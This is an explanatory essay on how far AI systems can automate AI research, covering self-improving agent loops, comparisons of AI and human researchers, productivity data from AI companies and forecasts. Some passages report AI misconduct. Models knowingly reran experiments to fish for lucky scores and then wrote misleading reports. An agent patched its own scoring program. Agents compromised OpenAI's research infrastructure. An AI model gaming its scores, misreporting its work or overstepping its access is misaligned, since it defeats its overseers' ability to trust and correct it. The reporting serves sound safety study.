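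However, each series had only about a hundred tasks, which gives a system little time to make up for the tokens it used to improve itself. In one setting, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improving itself, and then needed 30 million fewer than the note-keeping agent to do 89 tasks, with similar accuracy. If it had stopped improving there and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would have saved as many as it had used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks, which a popular coding agent would complete very quickly.

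Self-improving systems may also be able to test their changes less. Huxiu describes ELITE, which writes several variants of an agent, reads their code and combines the compatible features into a new version without scoring the variants on tasks. On a harder version of SWE-bench, its score rose from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same test but took almost nine times as long. People still need to test the finished agent before they can trust it.

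### Why a fixed score makes the loop easier

In all these experiments, people chose the goal and a computer could score progress towards it. If the scoring is reliable, a system can improve even when most of its ideas are bad. AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites and still made progress because it could test each one automatically.

Open-ended research often has no such score. Researchers decide which questions are worth asking, and sometimes notice that an unexpected result matters more than the one they were looking for. That takes research taste, which other experiments test more directly. Peer review also has no answer key, so the hyperagent experiments scored agents on whether they predicted past decisions to accept or reject papers. An agent could become very good at predicting these decisions without writing a helpful review.

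The system also has to be kept from changing how it is scored. One task in AIDE² had a faulty scoring program, which crashed on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent included a patch that fixed the fault. The patch helped, but an agent that can repair its own test could presumably weaken it too.

Still, much of AI development has clear scores, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. Loops like these could take over much of that work while people keep choosing the goals and tests. People did nothing during AIDE²'s eight-day run, but they had already decided what counted as a better agent.

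Building a better frontier model this way would be much slower, because the benefits of some changes to training only appear in a large run. If each of AIDE²'s 99 rewrites had needed a three-month training run, one after another, the experiment would have taken about 25 years. Unless small experiments can predict the results of large ones, the AI systems will have to choose which changes to try well enough to need far fewer attempts.

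## Experiments comparing AI, people and teams

Researchers have started to test how well AI systems choose what to try, usually by giving them problems that skilled people have also worked on. In some experiments the AI works alone, and in others it works with a person, which is closer to how AI companies work now.

### Choosing experiments for a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste: choosing experiments for a problem that someone else has set, and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. To separate this skill from programming, they had each researcher, human or AI, describe experiments in words. The same AI coder always wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt ended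 after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, put at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

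The test was hard for the model because its average attempt had to compete with the best of several experts, but it also suited AI because the problems came with quick and reliable scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four of the problems without telling them how the scoring worked or showing them any scores, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. Experts didn't try this version, and they might have slowed down just as much.

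The multiplier also excludes any improvement beyond the expert's best score. It measures only how much sooner a model reaches that score. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, which Jaffe and Sherburn measured separately, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So recent models have improved more at reaching good answers quickly than at finding much better ones.

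An AI classifier with web access examined 540 of the models' final entries and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human entries had none either. Of the human entries, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined published techniques, and 8% changed a published technique in some way. TasteVal is therefore good evidence about research that succeeds by combining known ideas well, but it doesn't show whether AI or people are better at inventing new ones.

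The experts had one clear advantage in that the strongest of them first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the top models, rarely repeated an experiment.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can invent new methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its researchers gave each of two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time and told them to devise a new way to improve an already trained language model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper about that method or had internet access.

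Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently because the model copied older methods it had access to. Its method also slowed training, and achieved only 15% of the human method's gain in the same amount of training time.

When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Their working notes show that they did this knowingly. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Both then wrote misleading reports; Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. In TasteVal, an audit found no cheating in the top models' final entries, but Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and instructions to make cheating difficult.

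Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, so they had less to invent. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method, but neither model matched the original.

These are poor results for AI, but they compare it with one successful human method and leave out the many people who tried to invent training methods and failed. Nobody tested whether a second group of human researchers, given 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet, would find something as good.

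### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems with no automatic score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

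The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, so the engineering wasn't the problem, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some as their own early approaches.

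The agents did poorly when those ideas ran into problems. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. The reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers had repeatedly pointed out many of the same faults in earlier drafts, but the agents mainly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

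Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. More time probably wouldn't have helped the agents, because the reviewers objected to their choice of data and experiments, not to how few there were.

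A better model might do better, however. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, while the later Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3.

AI-written papers have sometimes passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues don't think such results show much, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

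In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions within a given research area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers' ratings against human decisions, so they are only a rough guide.

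### Anthropic's three tests

Anthropic's June 2026 report on self-improvement describes a test that the company runs with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

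Anthropic gives no figure for what people achieve with more time, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the improvement from one model to the next more informative.

Another test concerned whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. The lowest expected score is the weak model's own, and the highest is the strong model's when it is trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%.

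The agents worked a total of 800 hours, and their computing cost about $18,000. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents put in about ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. According to Anthropic's technical account of the experiment, nine agents worked in parallel, each starting from a different research direction. The different starting directions may have mattered a lot, since they would have kept the agents from all settling on the same idea too early, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did.

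In the remaining test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had each suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the AI had the better idea. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

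But Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice wasn't very good. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision in a project were like one of these two groups, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would win more than half the time overall only if researchers chose poorly in over two-thirds of their decisions. This is a rough calculation from two unusual samples, but it suggests that the 64% result is far from showing better judgement than a researcher's.

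The result is more encouraging for teams of people and AI. An AI that often suggests a better idea when a researcher is about to waste an afternoon is useful, as long as the researcher can tell good advice from bad.

### Judging other people's ideas

Several groups have tested AI's judgement without asking it to do the research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. A model with better taste than the researchers would also lose marks for disagreeing with them, but there is little reason to think this explains a score so close to guessing.

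*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The proposals reached 18% of the human level in matching the ideas in those papers. The AI systems could find the topics that people were working on but rarely arrived at the specific approaches. Proposals that resembled no human paper could still have been good, but they got the lowest ratings from experts who didn't know where the proposals came from.

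METR also tested models on judgement tasks in the November 2026 evaluations that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

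Programming skill only partly predicts this kind of ability. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether models choose well when a long task could proceed in different ways. Scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified explain 39% of the variation in how well models do this. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. It did seem to help in TasteVal, perhaps because the models there could think about results as they came in, while for many of the choices in *The Tasteful Agent* the deciding evidence appears only later.

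### People with and without AI

The best-known trial of people working with AI is now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to be wary of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

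METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but the results were hard to interpret. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but the margins of error included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than these figures, because some developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

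A newer trial avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much a better AI system helps a person on a short AI research task, but not how much better a person and an AI do together than the AI alone.

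Like Anthropic, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that human review delays AI-written code. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the firms' software output. When firms used AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

### When a person makes the AI worse

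A person and an AI working together can do better than the person alone but still worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pools the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

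In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system managed 73%, and people with the AI's help managed 69%, presumably because they overruled it too often when it was right. In another, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy, the AI system managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. Both results fit the general pattern that working together tended to improve on people alone when they were better than the AI to begin with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating something, such as a text, than at deciding between options.

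If the same holds for AI research, a team should easily beat an agent on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set. On problems like TasteVal's, an expert who can overrule Opus 5.5 might make the results worse. But the 106 experiments mostly involved short, simple tasks and AI systems from before 2024. The person in a research team also doesn't have to weigh in on every decision. They could let the AI choose the experiments and only check whether an improvement is real, a task the best experts in TasteVal did better than the models.

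### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | What people decided beforehand | Automatic score? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | The program and what counts as correct | Yes | AI far beyond what a person does in a day |
| TasteVal | The problem and how to score it | Yes | Best model ahead of the best expert attempts |
| Anthropic's supervision problem | The problem and how to score it | Yes | AI far ahead, with many more hours |
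| Epoch AI's invention test | The kind of method and how to score it | Yes | AI far behind a published human method |
| Kirgis and colleagues' questions | The question | No | Clear rejections for both papers |

As with the self-rewriting systems, an automatic score helps by showing when an idea has failed, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at recognizing on their own. But scores can also overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests.

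But Epoch AI's test also had a score, and the models still did badly. The reason seems to be that they had to match a new idea. In TasteVal, a good combination of published techniques was enough to match the experts, who were mostly combining published techniques too.

How AI agents compare with people also depends on the length of the task. In late 2024, agents did much better than human experts on machine-learning tasks when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours. Today's agents can work for days, but a longer project contains more decisions that could go wrong. An agent that makes a sound choice 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of making 20 in a row. Its mistakes wouldn't matter much if it noticed and corrected them, as people often do.

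Almost none of these experiments let the AI choose the problem. They are mainly evidence about carrying out research that people have already decided is worth doing, so even the best results are consistent with people setting the direction and AI doing the rest.

How much the failures matter depends on what kind of work AI development requires. Anthropic argues that ideas which change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, TasteVal and the speed test resemble the relevant work more closely than writing a NeurIPS paper does. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because the companies know best which of their advances came from tuning and which from new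 ideas.

### The comparison nobody has made

Weston and Foerster's claim that co-improvement is faster still lacks a proper test, because none of these experiments reports results for people, AI and mixed teams on the same open-ended question. TasteVal compares people against AI, but the experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. Kirgis and colleagues studied AI alone, and the human papers they used as a standard took much longer than six days. METR's trials compare developers working with and without AI.

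TasteVal would be fairly easy to extend by having a new group of experts work on the same eight problems with Opus 5.5. If their multiplier were 4, people would still be adding a lot, and if it were 2.3 or lower, they would be adding nothing, at least on problems of this kind. If each attempt cost the same as the existing expert attempts, 24 more would cost about $220,000, which is very little for a large AI company.

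An open-ended version would be much harder to run. It would need months of experts' time, reviewers who don't know which papers came from AI, and enough questions to average out luck. To make the contest fair, the organisers would also have to choose between giving each side the same deadline, which allows one attempt each, and giving each side the same budget. On equal budgets, Opus 5.5 could make about 32 attempts at a TasteVal problem for the price of one by an expert, and a person or another AI system would then have to recognise the best.

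Finding people willing to work without AI would be difficult too, as METR discovered. But the group without AI is the least important of the three for predicting who will build AGI, since no leading company is likely to try to build it without AI tools. The remaining comparison is between people working with AI and AI working alone, and testing that doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

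## What has been observed inside AI companies

Nobody has compared people working with AI to AI working alone on the same open-ended research, but AI companies build their models with teams of people and AI every day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how people and AI divide the work and how much faster it now goes.

### Who does what

A few years ago, people did every step of building a model themselves, apart from the computation. Now a researcher can describe an experiment to an agent, which writes and runs the code and can hand parts of the work to other agents for hours at a time. In June 2026, Anthropic quoted an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

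Some of the tasks are open-ended. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

Most of this is delegated execution on the four-step scale. Claude's search for the faulty setting is one step further along, where people only set direction, but it was a small job within a much larger project run by people.

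OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were doing more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text. That small fraction is limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. The record of human interventions is more informative. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

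People at OpenAI can also still stop the work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, compute for models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by giving more compute to other models. So the company could restrict one model without reducing its training work very much.

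### From lines of code to research

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

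Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company presumably didn't gain four years' worth of research, since it would never have asked anyone to spend four years on those errors.

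Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that half, total output rises by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight) in a standard economic model that gives coding and other work equal weight.

This result, an uplift of nearly three, depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend the time they save on that other work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same increase.

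The estimate falls if some of the code is padding. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as long as before for the same function, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about two. But Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem to write much longer code.

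Researchers might also be writing working code that nobody needs. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for one check, which they would never have done by hand. After allowing for such things, Kwa's best guess is an uplift of around 2.5.

Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times faster if compute stays the same. So an eightfold increase in code might less than double the rate of progress.

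Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and says many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

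According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic could give up AI and lose nothing if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing. Developers in METR's own trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so the newer survey is probably best read as evidence that staff find the newest models very useful.

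The extra code made human review a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But if people keep up with the extra code by letting AI do more of the checking, they hand over some of the judgment as well as the writing.

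Similarly, Anthropic's staff and their AI systems come up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company can pursue, so for now people choose among them.

### How much work OpenAI gives to agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent running day and night. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of an agent's time might be worth much more than an hour of a person's, or almost nothing if the agent is stuck.

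The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure.) Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median was about $150 in June and jumped in late July. Willison guesses that employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra around then.

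These amounts can be compared with the growth models, in which AI's share of research effort must exceed about 83% for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed human team, if r is 1.2. If a researcher costs OpenAI $4,000 per working day, or about $1 million a year (an invented figure), then $600 of AI use is 13% of the combined cost and $7,000 is 64%. If spending is a fair guide to effort, even the heavy users were below the threshold. Computing probably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, which would lower both shares. But the median had quadrupled in about two months, so the calculation may already be out of date.

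OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI's compute grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

OpenAI's researchers now post less often in the internal help channel where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help people fix their experiments because so few came. These changes in habits are harder to explain by wishful thinking than a high number in a survey would be. But they are evidence only about troubleshooting, and OpenAI warns that the whole research process won't speed up as much as its separate parts.

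### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures describe activity. METR tried to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, starting in mid-August 2026, with a small team whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

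METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025 on, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 is presumably closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. METR judges overall, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

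Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that one could still argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR's finding also surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

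METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it's unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work. The experiments had the same limitation, since AI did best when there was a score to improve. Anthropic could be getting faster at making models that are good at gradable tasks without getting much faster at making ones with good research taste.

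### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But the company also needs compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this compute contributed much of the speedup. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so Anthropic has a good reason to double its experiment compute too. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra labour makes progress 1.46 times faster and the extra compute makes it 1.37 times faster, which together doubles the pace.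 By this accounting, labour contributes 55% of the speedup and compute 45%, so METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

One of METR's interviewees supports this account, saying that ideas and compute now limit the work and code no longer does. The argument assumes, however, that Anthropic can buy more compute without the price per chip rising. If the price rises steeply, the company would have bought less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

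The two estimates may not conflict. If Anthropic added compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and 80% could be right. The split between labour and compute matters more for predicting what happens next, because a company that runs short of chips would lose the part of the acceleration that comes from compute, however good its AI systems are. The split also affects Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift, which assumes that AI has increased only the labour. If experiment compute rose by the same factor as labour, a two- to threefold uplift would be enough to make software improve two to three times as fast.

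### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

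Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, which gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two. They also can't check its claim that nothing obvious will prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That is a serious gap, since the growth models give very different predictions depending on whether experiments run short of compute. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

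METR's access was also limited. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but no other team can repeat the analysis from what is public. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full version.

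Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly fair. If the hidden evidence includes the training methods that made the models better, publishing it would help competitors speed up too. But the reason is weaker for other evidence, such as how often researchers overrule Claude, which would help outsiders a good deal and probably wouldn't help a competitor much.

### Self-reporting and commercial interest

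Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures in Anthropic's June report, and that the company published them days after filing to sell shares to the public. A product that seems to be building its own successor has obvious appeal to investors. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR's assessment also came out shortly before the planned share sale.

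METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The one time outsiders could compare a public Anthropic report with the private version, the public one made the acceleration look smaller. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

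Anthropic has promised extra safety measures if AI speeds up its research enough, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The company therefore has an incentive to make the speedup look large to investors and smaller to people worried about safety. Some of the uncertainty also has an innocent explanation, according to Benzinga (2026), because Anthropic's most concrete tests had become too easy to register further improvement.

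Leaders at both companies have also called for slower progress, Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026 and OpenAI's chief scientist in the same week that the company described its research acceleration, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. These calls are weak evidence that the acceleration is real. They would be unusual from people who only want to sell something, but a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good advertising. METR's access to the data is stronger evidence.

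### Faster together, but not necessarily alone

A doubling of the pace is good evidence that people make faster progress with the latest AI systems than they did with older ones, but not that the AI systems could make progress without people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

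Measuring the pace of progress more precisely wouldn't show whether people are still needed. Suppose agents do 95% of the work in a laboratory, and people do the other 5%, deciding which projects to continue. Removing the people would change nothing if the agents could make those decisions equally well, but it could ruin the laboratory if the agents would waste most of their time on dead ends. As long as the people stay, progress looks the same in both cases.

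Data on how often people step in are more relevant but hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude didn't need correcting. The increase may overstate Claude's progress towards independence, because another Claude model did the judging and people chose the tasks, perhaps giving Claude the ones they expected it to manage. OpenAI's data on interventions may instead understate its agents' independence, because a researcher might correct an agent that would later have noticed its own mistake.

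A company could learn more by choosing some of its projects at random and asking researchers not to intervene in them after setting the goal. If those projects turned out nearly as well as the rest, people's help along the way would be adding little. The experiment would waste some compute and annoy a few researchers. It also wouldn't test whether AI can choose the goals. For that, the company would have to let agents pick some of the projects too, then wait months to see whether they had picked well.

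## What forecasters and developers expect

Forecasts of when AI development could continue without people will depend heavily on judgement until a company lets agents choose and run research projects without help. Most of these forecasts give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability. Anthropic's June 2026 report is unusual because it also describes what people would be doing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

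Anthropic describes three possible futures:

1. The trend stalls. The judgement that makes someone a great researcher might not come from more compute and data, or chips and electricity might run short.
2. AI systems do much of the work of AI development, but people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.
3. AI systems build their own successors. The supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms set the pace, while people mostly oversee and check the work.

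Anthropic thinks the first future is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. It believes AI development is probably heading into the second, and calls the third plausible. It gives no dates or probabilities.

The second future may only be a stage on the way to the third. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. That precedent is encouraging but only loosely comparable. A person can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, which makes the skill easy to train, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice can take months.

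In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He imagines telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do the rest.

Clark's forecast is compatible with Anthropic's report if the team stage comes first and ends within about two and a half years. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do. As quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, it is that the system "could autonomously build its own successor", but a company with such a system could still keep people in charge. The forecast could also be correct even if people help build the first AGI. For example, a team of people and AI systems might build it in early 2028, and that AGI might then build its successor alone.

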